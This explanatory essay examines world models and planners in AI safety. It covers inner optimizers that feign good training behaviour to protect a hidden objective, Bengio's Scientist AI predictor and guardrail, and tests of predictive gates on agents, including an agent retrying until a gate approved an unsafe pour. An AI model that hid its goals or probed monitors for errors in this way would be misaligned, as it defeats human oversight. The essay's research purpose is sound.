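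The models planned much less when they wrote rhyming couplets. They often identified a suitable rhyme early, but even the larger ones seldom shaped the line to lead up to it. Earlier research by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku did shape its lines this way. How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on artificial grammars mainly prepared the next few symbols, while models trained to find paths prepared much further ahead.

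These results are ambiguous as evidence that predictors become agents, because any accurate predictor of English should write "an" when "accountant" is likely to come next. The right probability for "an" depends on what follows it. The ability did grow with model size, and 14 billion parameters is small by current standards, so today's largest models may plan further ahead.

Some developers now deliberately combine planning and world modeling in one system, so planning does not have to emerge inside the world model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model that simulates the environments in which software agents work, and explores using such a model both as a separate simulator and as part of the agent itself. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that recent models blur the boundaries between predicting the world and generating actions.

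### Inner optimizers

The more serious worry is that a predictor could acquire a goal. The standard account of this worry is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The paper considers networks that learn to search internally for options that score well on an objective of their own. It calls them mesa-optimizers, though many researchers now say *inner optimizers*. Training adjusts a network based only on its outputs, so the inner objective has to produce good outputs only in the situations that training covers, and it may favour different outputs elsewhere. In the worst case the paper describes, the network performs well during training to prevent training from changing its objective.

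A world model of this kind might forecast accurately on every recorded trip but bias its forecasts once the hospital relied on them. Auditors who swapped the planner's objective would see no change in the forecasts, since the bias would serve a goal unrelated to the planner's. The goal independence premise could therefore hold while coverage failed.

The Sokoban and chess experiments support the first step of this argument, that ordinary training can produce internal look-ahead, and in Sokoban something close to a search, without anyone designing it. The second step, from an internal search to an objective that conflicts with training, has no comparable support in these studies. The Sokoban network's plans were for solving the puzzle, and Leela's look-ahead had so little control over its moves that a preference for safe ones could override it. However, Bush, Jenner and their colleagues studied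 small networks and were looking for plans, not hidden objectives. Their results would not have revealed an objective that affected behavior only outside the training situations.

The risk also depends on how developers train the predictor. Planning how to change the environment clearly helps a network rewarded for solving Sokoban, but it is less useful to one trained only to match recorded outcomes.

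### The same choices from different beliefs

If auditors can't see inside a component, they might hope to work out from its choices what it expects and what it wants. In general they can't. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a decision theory in the 1960s in which an agent assigns a probability and a value to every possibility, including its own choices. Two agents can assign different probabilities and values and still have identical preferences:

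| Possibility | Robot A: probability | Robot A: value | Robot B: probability | Robot B: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the fast corridor, which is clear | 0.40 | 10 | 0.52 | 7.7 |
| Takes the fast corridor, which is blocked | 0.10 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Takes the slow corridor | 0.50 | 6 | 0.45 | 6.7 |

For Robot A, the fast corridor is clear 80% of the time when it goes that way (0.40 out of 0.50), and for Robot B about 95% (0.52 out of 0.55). But both robots take the fast corridor, because its average value is higher than the slow one's (8.0 versus 6 for A, and 7.3 versus 6.7 for B). They also rank every other combination of these possibilities in the same order. Probability times value is the same for both robots in every row, so B's higher probabilities exactly offset its lower values.

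The general rule for producing such pairs is

P′(X) = P(X) × (cV(X) + d)

V′(X) = (aV(X) + b) / (cV(X) + d)

where X is any possibility, P and V are the old probability and value, and P′ and V′ are the new ones. The constants must satisfy ad − bc > 0, cV(X) + d must be positive for every possibility, and the new probabilities must add up to 1. The table uses a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.1 and d = 0.3.

If the corridor is clear only 80% of the time, Robot B has the kind of optimistic forecast that separation is supposed to prevent, and no record of its preferences would reveal it. When a world model outputs 0.95 through a typed interface, an auditor can easily catch the error by comparing that number with the trip log. The error is harder to catch when the forecast exists only inside a planner, as it does in the Sokoban network.

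This doesn't contradict the theorem about general agents, because there the auditor sets the goals and assumes that the agent pursues them well. Richens and colleagues point out that planning derives behaviour from a goal and a model, that other methods derive the goal from behaviour and a model, and that theirs derives the model from behaviour and a goal. Each needs two of the three, but an auditor who distrusts both a planner's goals and its private forecasts has only its behaviour. An older theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage does assign a unique set of beliefs to an agent based on its choices alone, but it requires much stricter assumptions about rationality. It could also assign beliefs to a robot that moves at random, and those beliefs wouldn't show what the robot had learned.

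### Soares's objection

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects that at some point in development, an AI system's abilities will suddenly generalize and its alignment won't. In an objection to Drexler, he argued that splitting such a system into services fails either because the services miss "the heart of intelligence" and are too weak to matter, or because one of them contains enough general intelligence to bring with it "a whole alignment problem".

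A commenter raised this objection under davidad's Open Agency Architecture post, and both davidad and Drexler replied. Drexler said he had never assumed limited intelligence in his argument about collusion and meant it to cover superintelligent systems too.

davidad accepted more of the objection. He agreed that one part of his design would contain that much intelligence, and he identified it as the part that searches for a policy. Formal specifications and model checking were supposed to keep it directed at the right objective. He also agreed that he was routing around the central problem, if that meant building a system to which humanity could defer forever. He called his proposal a compromise, motivated by short timelines and slow progress on the theory.

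Another commenter replied that the central problem arises much earlier, in the world-modelling stage, as soon as a system, in order to do something impressive, comes to understand things that people don't. davidad thought modelling would mostly consolidate known science, and that the superhuman ingenuity would go into engineering, where the checker could examine the result. He allowed for a few holes in the formal model, where an AI could deduce from the official theory that the real dynamics must be different.

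Neither Drexler's reply nor davidad's depends on keeping every component weak. Unlike Soares, both think people can safely use a very capable component without first making its goals trustworthy. Drexler would check it against other systems that have no reason to cooperate with it, which helps against collusion but not against a danger that all the systems miss. davidad would accept only formally verified policies, so his answer depends on how complete the formal model is.

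The experiments and theorems support one half of Soares's dilemma. A planner that is good at many long tasks must learn how its environment works, so designers can't put all the knowledge in one component and all the planning in another. But neither the experiments nor the theorems show that such a planner will also have a goal that conflicts with its designers'. If it does, davidad's design is safe only if people and their tools close the holes he conceded before a planner with a better model of the world than the formal one can find them.

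## Can a predictor be trained to have no stake in what its predictions cause?

Whether a world model acquires a goal depends partly on what its training rewards. Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and several co-authors proposed in 2025, bases its safety case on this. Its core is a *Predictor*, a network that estimates how likely statements are to be true and whose training never rewards it for what its answers cause. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, is trying to build it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the most developed safety case of this kind, which combines proof with informal argument.

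Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) traces the unintended goals of today's models to two stages of training. Models first learn to imitate text written by people pursuing goals, and they pick up those goals along with the patterns in the text. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for results, including the approval of human raters, and flattery often earns more approval than the truth. Scientist AI is meant to remove both sources.

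### From documents to probabilities

To avoid imitation, developers first rewrite the training data, a step called *contextualization*. They record measurements, program outputs and proven theorems as facts. They turn nearly everything else into *communication acts*, which state only that a particular source said something on a particular date. In an example from Lu and Bengio, the data records that a company said its product is safe, but leaves open whether it is.

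The Predictor then learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from prior beliefs and the data:

P_n(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D_n)

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context, P₀ is the prior and D_n is a fixed dataset of n records. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if its answers depend only on these inputs and not on what the answers would cause. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are misleading.

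Suppose a hospital wants to know whether the passage behind its operating theatres is safe for a delivery robot, and the prior probability is 0.5. A manager has written that it is safe. Because she wants quick deliveries, she would write this with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false, so her statement raises the probability only to 0.60. Then a trolley's sensor records an impact in the passage, which has a 5% chance of happening if the passage is safe and a 50% chance if it isn't. The probability falls to 0.13, but a model trained to imitate managers would still write that the passage is safe.

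Few real questions come with such simple numbers, so a second trained component, the *Explainer*, proposes intermediate statements that might matter, such as "the doors open into the passage". The Predictor estimates the probability of each statement, and the system averages over several sets of them. For every recorded claim x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among its statements. Training can then adjust the Predictor's estimate of x even if nobody observed x directly.

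This works only if the Predictor comes to treat "x is true" as a claim about the world rather than about what people say. Bengio and colleagues expect it to, because one fact can explain many records. For example, doors that open into the passage would explain a dented trolley, a porter's complaint and a warning notice. But a widespread misconception can also explain why many people make the same claim. The paper treats this expectation as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether the Predictor's answers stay the same when someone rewords or translates the question. It also lists requirements for contextualization but gives no algorithm for it.

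### Where the agency goes

The Predictor doesn't act. Any planning happens in a *scaffold*, a program that calls the Predictor and decides what to release, or in an untrusted AI agent that the scaffold may also call. The planner is therefore the scaffold or the agent, the world model is the Predictor, and they exchange statements and probabilities.

Before the scaffold releases an answer or allows an action, it uses the Predictor to estimate the probability that doing so would cause a harm the designers have specified. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, and the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead. The same check can apply to an agent's actions. In an example from Lu and Bengio, an agent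 proposes a software patch, and a Predictor estimates whether the patch will fix the fault, interrupt a service or open a new weakness.

The check, called the *guardrail*, compares the odds of harm with and without the release:

increase = logit P(harm | release) − logit P(harm | withhold)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The scaffold withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold, α. Many small increases can add up, though. Suppose the risk of harm is one in a million at the start, and each of 1,000 releases raises the log-odds by 0.01, just under the threshold. If the effects add, the total is 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and raises the risk to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore need a separate assumption that the guardrail keeps the total risk acceptable when the probabilities are exactly right. They also assume that withholding an answer is the safe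 choice, which may not hold for a forecast that a patient is about to collapse.

### What the training may not reward

Training is *consequence-invariant* if no part of it rewards, penalizes, ranks or selects a Predictor for the consequences of its answers, whether actual, predicted or merely wanted.

| Step in developing the Predictor | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Scoring its answers against a fixed set of records | Yes |
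| Asking it to predict what would follow from releasing an answer | Yes |
| Choosing a checkpoint by its error on the fixed records | Yes |
| Rewarding answers that users like | No |
| Rewarding it when its released forecasts come true | No |
| Rewarding it because its answers lead to fewer accidents | No |
| Choosing a checkpoint by its results in deployment | No |
| Adding records of what happened in deployment to the data for a later training run | Yes, as ordinary observations |

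A Predictor rewarded for preventing accidents has an incentive to exaggerate risks, so this design bans rewarding it for safe results. Only the scaffold, including its guardrail, may favour safety, and it does so through written rules that people can read. The ban is stricter than training separation, which only keeps the planner's success out of the Predictor's training signal. It would also rule out the usefulness reward in JANUS, the guard whose forecasts were rewarded for leading a judge to the right verdict. Separate training more than tripled JANUS's failure rate, so the ban could make such guards much less reliable.

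Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version based on symmetry. For example, a number might start at 0 and move up or down by 1 at random, with the published forecast of each move affecting which way it goes. Swapping "up" and "down" throughout the future produces a world that was equally likely beforehand. A consequence-invariant Predictor must give mirror-image answers in that mirror-image world. A Predictor whose forecasts pushed the number towards +10 from both sides would violate this requirement, because its mirror image pushes towards −10.

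In the same example, a Predictor could push the number towards 0 without breaking the symmetry rule, since 0 is its own mirror image. Outside games of chance, two futures that people care about are rarely mirror images. A week in which the hospital's pharmacy runs out of a drug differs from a normal week in many ways besides the shortage. The paper notes that the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, but does not analyse that question. It also acknowledges that outsiders would find the property hard to test, and that the exact relation between the mathematical version and the plain rule needs more work. In practice, the safety case therefore relies mostly on the plain rule, which auditors can check by reading the training code and the records of how developers chose checkpoints.

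### Forecasts that make themselves true

A prediction can affect the outcome it predicts. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the team's World Cup results. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and then throwing the match.

A predictor can't act directly, but its forecasts can change what people do. Suppose a hospital publishes the probability that its pharmacy will run out of a certain drug this week. If the published figure is 0.5 or more, the wards stock up, and the true probability becomes 0.95. If it is lower, they don't, and the true probability is 0.30. Forecasts of 0.30 and 0.95 would therefore both be correct once published. If training scored published forecasts by their squared error, the average penalty would be 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 for the 0.30 forecast and 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, for the 0.95 forecast. Training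 for accuracy alone would then favour the forecast that makes a shortage more likely.

Consequence-invariant training removes this incentive by never scoring the Predictor on what followed its own releases. The Predictor still has to understand the effect, so Bengio and colleagues treat a released prediction as an intervention, written do(release q). Training asks what the probability would be if the system were to publish q, for various values of q, and no signal flows back from the imagined release to the Predictor's parameters. For the drug, the right answer is 0.95 when q is 0.6 and 0.30 when q is 0.2. A forecast is *self-consistent* if it equals the answer to its own question:

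q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

where Q is the Predictor's estimate.

The scaffold in this design must still choose between 0.30 and 0.95, and it does so by a written rule. Bengio and colleagues allow it to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm, which here is 0.30. *The Scientist AI*, an earlier overview from LawZero (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), suggests choosing without regard to consequences, for example by taking the forecast that commits least about the future. These rules can conflict. If the self-consistent forecasts were 0.05 and 0.70, the scaffold would publish 0.05 under the first rule. Under the second, if "commits least" means closest to 0.5, it would publish 0.70 and make a shortage fourteen times as likely. Either choice influences what the hospital does, but people can inspect and change a written rule much more easily than a preference hidden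 in a network's weights.

Sometimes no forecast is self-consistent. Suppose porters clear the beds from a corridor whenever the published probability that it is clear falls below 0.5, which raises the true probability to 0.95. Otherwise they leave the corridor alone, and the true probability is 0.30. No published figure can be right, so the scaffold searches for the one with the smallest error. That figure is 0.5, which is off by 0.2.

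All this requires accurate answers about releases that never happened, and Fornasiere and colleagues call that an open problem. If the hospital has only published low figures, its records don't show what the wards would do after a high one. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the data, though real wards may respond differently.

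### A bound made of two unmeasured numbers

Training that rewards only accuracy might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount, compared with releasing nothing. They consider harms, such as escaping human oversight, that would require the Predictor to underestimate the danger many times in a coordinated way.

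Their theorem compares Predictors with similar training losses. The loss measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the exact posterior, and a *loss band* contains all Predictors whose losses fall within a narrow range. The bound is

P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training, when the network's parameters are random. C_bad is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. After training, the share in every band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell, and so is the overall share, because it is an average over the bands. This bound holds at each step of training, so it still applies if developers stop early.

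| R_shell | C_bad | Bound on the probability of a dangerous Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 100 million | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in a billion | More than 1 billion | None, since the product exceeds 1 |

The theorem is sound, but its practical value depends entirely on two numbers that nobody has measured. The paper argues that both should be small but says neither is "directly computable in practice". People choose the remaining quantities, such as the guardrail's threshold and the acceptable increase in risk.

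The argument for a small R_shell is that coordinated errors are rare among all possible errors. The paper gives the example of a Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot that could slowly harm 100 users. Harming each user requires the Predictor to wrongly judge 100 replies safe, so harming all of them requires 10,000 errors. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

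Bengio and colleagues offer that figure only as an illustration, and it is doubtful that the errors are independent. Errors can share a cause, as they did when engineers relied on votes among separately written programs. All 10,000 errors could come from one fault, such as a tendency to treat slow psychological damage as harmless. If 1 Predictor in 1,000 in some band has that fault, R_shell is at least 0.001, and a C_bad of 1,000 leaves no bound. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a systematic misreading would clash with related statements that the Predictor has to get right, and so would raise the loss. They require training to include safety questions often enough for errors on them to count. They also concede that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the errors behind the harm hardly affect the loss.

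For C_bad, the argument is that nothing in training favors the dangerous Predictors. They could become more common only if danger happened to correlate with something that does guide training, such as the size of the gradients. Researchers could test for such a correlation by choosing a harmless proxy for danger and checking whether the gradients predict it. Measuring C_bad itself is much harder, because it compares trained networks with random networks that predict equally well, and those are too rare to find by random sampling.

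Experiments could at least refute the claim that R_shell is small. Researchers could train many Predictors from different random starts, attack those with similar losses, and count how many turn out to be dangerous. Finding many would be strong evidence against the claim, but finding none would prove little, because nobody can train a billion Predictors to look for a dangerous one.

Readers who reject the argument about C_bad can rely on a simpler result. As computation increases, the Predictor should approach the exact posterior, and its guardrail should become as safe as one that uses exact probabilities. This result doesn't depend on R_shell or C_bad, but it describes a limit and doesn't establish how close any real Predictor has come to it.

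### Goals, hidden knowledge and retraining

One objection is that a network might develop a goal because having goals helps it predict. A commenter on *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, countered that real predictors are models fitted to past observations and then extrapolated, and contain no agent that wants to be right. The reply was that the best-fitting model may itself be a consequentialist, which chooses outputs for their effects, because that kind of reasoning works on so many different problems.

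Bengio and colleagues answer that their bound covers a harmful pattern whether it comes from an inner optimizer or an ordinary approximation error, because either way it needs coordinated errors on safety questions. This is an advantage, because the safety case doesn't depend on detecting hidden goals. But an inner optimizer can coordinate errors efficiently, since a single goal can produce thousands that fit together. If goal-directed networks predict unusually well, training will favour them even if it never rewards them for the consequences of their predictions, and C_bad could be large. Researchers have found look-ahead in networks that play chess and Sokoban, but that doesn't settle whether training would favour goal-directed predictors, because looking ahead is not the same as having a goal.

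Another objection is that the Predictor may contain information that its answers leave out. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information *eliciting latent knowledge*. For example, the Predictor's internal activations might represent the swing doors while its stated probability that the passage is safe stays at 0.95. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reviews research showing a similar mismatch in current language models, which represent internally whether a statement is true but sometimes produce outputs that disagree with that representation.

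Contextualization removes one reason for the gap, because a question in factual form is about what is true, not what a person would say. As a further check, the Explainer has to state what a prediction relies on, the Predictor has to assign a probability to each statement, and training penalizes inconsistent probabilities. Training should therefore penalize an excuse that merely sounds good. Neither method exposes knowledge that the network can't put into words, and Bengio and colleagues say that they have only partly solved the problem. They argue that hidden knowledge becomes dangerous only if it leads to coordinated errors, so the argument again depends on C_bad and R_shell.

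Within one training run, the Predictor can't gain anything by influencing future data, because it learns from a fixed dataset. With retraining, however, earlier forecasts help shape what later Predictors learn. Suppose this year's Predictor publishes a forecast of 0.95, the wards stock up and the drug runs out. Next year's training data will include that shortage. The next Predictor may learn that shortages are common if the records omit the published forecast, but if they include it, the Predictor can learn that the forecast helped cause the shortage.

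Developers also select between training runs. Bengio and colleagues want no deployment results to influence the choice of future Predictors, but a company that drops an unpopular version and changes its method is letting them do so. To follow the rule fully, it would have to decide how to train the next Predictor without considering how the last one performed in use. Few organizations could work that way for long, and regulators would not want them to ignore accidents. A less strict practice would be to record each accident as data and leave the training method unchanged.

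### What the safety case leaves out

The theorem concerns only the danger that the Predictor itself becomes misaligned. Bengio and colleagues exclude several other ways in which a system built around it could do harm:

| Excluded | What it could mean for the hospital |
|---|---|
| Honest mistakes | No record mentions the swing doors, so the Predictor rates the passage as safe |
| Misuse | A thief uses accurate forecasts to choose a time to rob the pharmacy |
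| Adversarial inputs | Someone plants false records or words a query to mislead the Predictor |
| Agents built on top | A planner searches a million routes for one that the Predictor rates as safe |
| Interacting Predictors | Two hospitals' Predictors forecast shortages, and each hospital reacts to the other's forecast |

The theorem doesn't rule out mistakes caused by gaps in the data, because it measures danger by the exact posterior rather than by what actually happens. If the data don't reveal a hazard, a Predictor that misses it still counts as safe. Consequence-invariant training therefore supports the premise that the world model's errors don't depend on the planner's goals, but gives little support to the premise that the model covers every danger.

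Contextualization should give some protection against adversarial inputs. If a web page contains the words "ignore all previous instructions", the Predictor receives only the information that somebody wrote them. Contextualization also makes planted records less effective, but an attacker who could influence much of the data, or the program that labels it, might still succeed.

The exclusion of agents matters most for a system with a planner. The theorem relies on harmful errors being too scattered to combine, but a planner that searches hard can combine them by picking the plans on which the Predictor is most mistaken. Lu and Bengio make the Predictor one of several layers, alongside ordinary software controls, independent verifiers and human approval.

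Bengio also wants to build agents from the Predictor. In April 2026 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that one can choose actions by asking an honest predictor how likely each is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal. He said training the predictor in a modified way would give such an agent the same kind of guarantee. The July paper leaves agents to future work and warns that training the Predictor on feedback from its own actions would bring back the pressure the design is meant to exclude.

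### Critics and progress

Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be as solid in practice as it is on paper, and that they think it may arrive too late to matter because the leading companies are moving so fast. Wiblin himself asked why the companies weren't investing in Scientist AI if, as Bengio thinks, it might be more capable than current models as well as more honest. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps companies focused on small changes to their current methods.

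Cost is another obstacle. Bengio says the project can reuse most of today's techniques and data, but under the design the Predictor must start from random parameters, since a pretrained language model might already have absorbed human goals. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million, and Bengio estimated that a model to rival the largest ones would cost billions. Cheaper experiments could start from an existing language model and test whether the new training makes it more honest, though the safety argument wouldn't apply to the result.

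The safety paper reports no experiments. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' AI agents.

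## What happens when a separate world model checks today's AI agents?

Developers can already give a language-model agent a separate predictor. One model call proposes an action, a second forecasts its consequences, and a *gate*, a rule applied to the forecast, may block the action. In recent tests, gates made agents break fewer rules in digital work but were much less reliable in household tasks. Some of the improvement didn't depend on correct forecasts. Using ordinary software to keep two language models apart has worked more consistently, though against a different danger.

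### Advice and vetoes

Zhao and colleagues tested four language models as agents in three settings. With *no prediction*, the agent acts without a predictor. With *advice*, the agent can query a predictor about an action it is considering, but doesn't have to follow the prediction. With *gating*, the predictor examines each eligible action before the agent takes it, and the gate sends risky ones back to the agent. The agent can then propose a replacement, which the gate also checks. By default, the same model served as both agent and predictor.

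One set of tests, HarnessAudit, covers digital work such as publishing a report or filing a compliance document. It gives an agent two scores from 0 to 100. Adherence measures how well the agent respects limits on tools, files and information, and completion measures how much of the task it finishes.

| Agent | Adherence: no prediction | Advice | Gating | Completion: no prediction | Advice | Gating |
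|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | 83.63 | 84.42 | 82.41 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 | 88.07 | 88.21 | 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 | 85.69 | 84.22 | 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 | 89.81 | 83.31 | 85.15 |

Gating raised adherence for all four models, but two of them finished noticeably less work. GPT-5.6-Terra's adherence rose by 5.78 points, while its completion fell by 4.66 points. Advice helped little and lowered adherence for two models. Agents asked for advice in 25% to 47% of the digital tasks and usually changed their next action afterwards, but at most 20% of the recorded changes turned an unsafe action into a safe one.

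The other tests, IS-Bench, are simulated household chores. Gating raised the share of chores completed safely from 20% to 33% for Gemini, but lowered it from 28% to 21% for GLM and slightly for the other two agents. Small differences in these tests mean little. GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for advice on the chores, yet it safely completed 27.5% of them without the predictor and 22.0% with the predictor available, so either chance or the mere mention of the tool moved the result by more than five points.

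Gating also used 6.31 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as working without prediction in the digital tasks, and 3.15 times as many in the household ones. *DreamGuard* (2026), which proposes a cheaper predictive guard, criticizes language-model look-ahead for its cost per action.

Zhao and colleagues modelled their gate on *SafePred* (2026), which reports better results. In its tests on agents that operate computers, predictive guards recognized long-term risks better than guards that only react to the current step. But *SafePred* also concludes from its failures that such guards are only as good as the predictor's reasoning and the written safety policy. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, since they come from different tests and mostly different models, but they suggest that a developer can't assume a gate that helps in one setting will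 help as much in another.

### Would a different predictor help?

If an agent and its predictor share blind spots, using a different model as the predictor should catch more mistakes. Zhao and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-27B as the agent.

| Predictor | Adherence: no prediction | Advice | Gating | Gain from gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B (same model) | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | 8.29 |
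| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 78.79 | 72.89 | 81.52 | 2.73 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.40 | 72.62 | 81.11 | 3.71 |

The gain was smaller with a different model. Advice still lowered adherence, and gating still slightly lowered completion. The figures in the first column come from the same agent with no predictor, so their two-point spread is a rough estimate of the noise. The difference between the gains is larger than that.

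This is a poor result for weight separation, but the experiment didn't measure which mistakes each predictor caught. Qwen may simply be stricter than the other two and block more actions whichever model proposed them. Correlated errors could still matter for the rare, serious failures that a safety case is about, because a score averaged over ordinary office work barely measures those. Wang and colleagues say a world model's evaluation of another system counts as evidence only if the world model is independent enough of that system and its simulations cover the situations in which people will use the system. Changing the supplier helps with independence at most.

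### What accuracy hides

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven predictors on recordings, without letting them affect any agent. The predictors forecast whether the current action, or a particular later one, would break a rule. They forecast up to five actions ahead in the digital tasks and up to two in the household tasks.

Many of the predictors were accurate overall but missed a large share of the risky actions. This can easily happen when most actions are harmless. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recorded actions break a rule, and a predictor flags 10 of those and nothing else. It is right about 960 actions, or 96%, but misses 80% of the violations. A developer who picked the predictor with the highest accuracy could easily pick one that seldom gives a warning.

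Several predictors got much worse after the first action. They caught fewer of the later violations and less often named a rule that the agent went on to break, even where their accuracy hardly changed. Some recovered at later steps. The decline matters because the main reason to include a world model in the guard is to look ahead. A gate that is reliable only for the next action might stop a delivery robot at the entrance to a passage with swing doors, but it would not prevent the earlier turn that left the robot with no other route.

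### Safer with the forecasts reversed

To find out whether the gains came from the forecasts, Zhao and colleagues tampered with them. They did this in five ways, and in a sixth test they replaced the forecast with the result of trying the action in a *sandbox*, a separate copy of the environment. These are some of the results for Qwen3.5-27B in the digital tasks:

| What the gate and the agent received | Adherence | Completion |
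|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 76.81 | 83.63 |
| The normal forecast | 85.10 | 82.41 |
| The original verdict, with an irrelevant explanation | 88.56 | 71.92 |
| A reversed forecast, with risky marked as safe and safe as risky | 90.13 | 13.67 |
| The result of a sandbox trial | 84.71 | 78.30 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents don't use the content of predictions faithfully. But four of the five kinds of tampering changed only the explanation and other details, not the predictor's verdict of risky or safe, so the gate could still block the right actions. Those four tests show that Qwen didn't need a sensible explanation to stay within the rules, although it finished less of its work without one. They don't show that the verdicts were useless. With Gemini as the agent, three of the same changes lowered both adherence and completion.

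The reversed forecast is more troubling because it produced the higher score, even though a gate that blocks safe actions and passes dangerous ones should make an agent much less safe. It probably scored higher because most actions are safe, so a reversed gate blocks most of them, and an agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule. With Gemini, the reversed forecast raised adherence to a perfect 100 and cut completion to 4.70.

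A rise in adherence is therefore not evidence that the world model's forecasts are right, because a gate can raise the score just by obstructing the agent. The safety case needs that evidence for its coverage premise. Developers could use the reversed forecast as drug researchers use a placebo. If a guard scores no better on safety than its reversed version, the score can't support a claim about the guard's predictions. Developers would have to compare guards that let the agent complete the same amount of work.

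Trying an action in a sandbox copy of the environment predicts its immediate effect almost perfectly, but adherence was no higher than with the learned predictor. Better forecasts of single actions would therefore probably not have removed the remaining violations. Some of these arise over several steps, and the available checks may not cover others.

One household case shows how a gate can block an unsafe action and later allow it. The agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the first attempt, and the predictor recommended switching the strip off. The agent tried, but the strip couldn't be switched off in the simulation. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor put the risk at 0.45, below the gate's threshold of 0.7, so the agent poured. The pour failed the safety check.

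The second attempt was no safer than the first. Each retry gives the predictor another chance to be wrong, so repeated proposals act as a search for its errors even if the agent isn't trying to find them. If a predictor passes 1 in 20 unsafe proposals and its mistakes are independent, an agent that makes five unsafe proposals has a 23% chance of getting at least one approved. Limiting retries would reduce this risk but leave more tasks unfinished.

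### Agents with a perfect simulator

An agent can also fail to benefit from a good forecast. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models that handle both pictures and text simulate an action before taking it. The tasks included steering a robot arm, navigating a building and solving Sokoban puzzles. The "world model" was an exact copy of the real environment, so its predictions were correct.

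Access to the simulator lowered the average success rate of six of the nine models. Only GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini improved, by one and two percentage points. Llama-4-Maverick consulted the simulator in almost every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 consulted it in about a fifth of the tasks. When Qian and colleagues instructed the models to simulate every action before taking it, results got even worse.

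Many agents kept replanning after each simulation without making progress. Others simulated only the option they already favoured. In questions about pictures, where a video generator served as the world model, such a simulation could produce a plausible scene that matched a wrong guess and so seemed to confirm it. Qian and colleagues suggest that agents should instead simulate several possibilities and compare the results.

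These models are now old, but the agents that Zhao and colleagues tested in late 2026 behaved in some of the same ways. In one case, an agent that was ready to file a compliance report first queried the predictor about it. The predictor predicted no violation, and the agent took this as confirmation and filed the report without further checks. The evaluators recorded a breach of an access rule.

This problem mostly affects agents that receive forecasts as text and can ignore them. In LeCun's design and in Meta's robot, the planner is a search procedure that ranks plans by their predicted results, so it can't ignore a forecast. But it will act on a wrong forecast just as it would on a correct one.

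### World models that expect success

A guard may also face people who want its forecasts to be wrong. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) tested two world models, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model, that predict what a computer will do when an agent runs a command. Each model had to give the output and exit code of 700 short programs written to be hard to predict. An exit code is a number that shows whether a program ended normally.

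Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the right exit code for 91% of the programs and the right output for 48%. For Code World Model, the figures were 77% and 23%. In the worst category, Qwen-AgentWorld got the output wrong 95% of the time. The programs were deliberately difficult, so these results are closer to a guard's accuracy against someone choosing commands to fool it than to its accuracy in ordinary use.

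Even the exit-code figures are less impressive than they look, because 612 of the 700 programs ended normally. A predictor that always forecast a normal ending would have been right 87% of the time. Of the 88 programs that ended in an error or ran out of time or memory, Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the exit code correctly for about 46%, and Code World Model for about 2%. Both models also underestimated programs' running time in 95% of cases.

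This bias towards predicting success is a problem for a safety check because the check could miss failures. The bias doesn't come from a planner's goals, so swapping the objective wouldn't reveal it.

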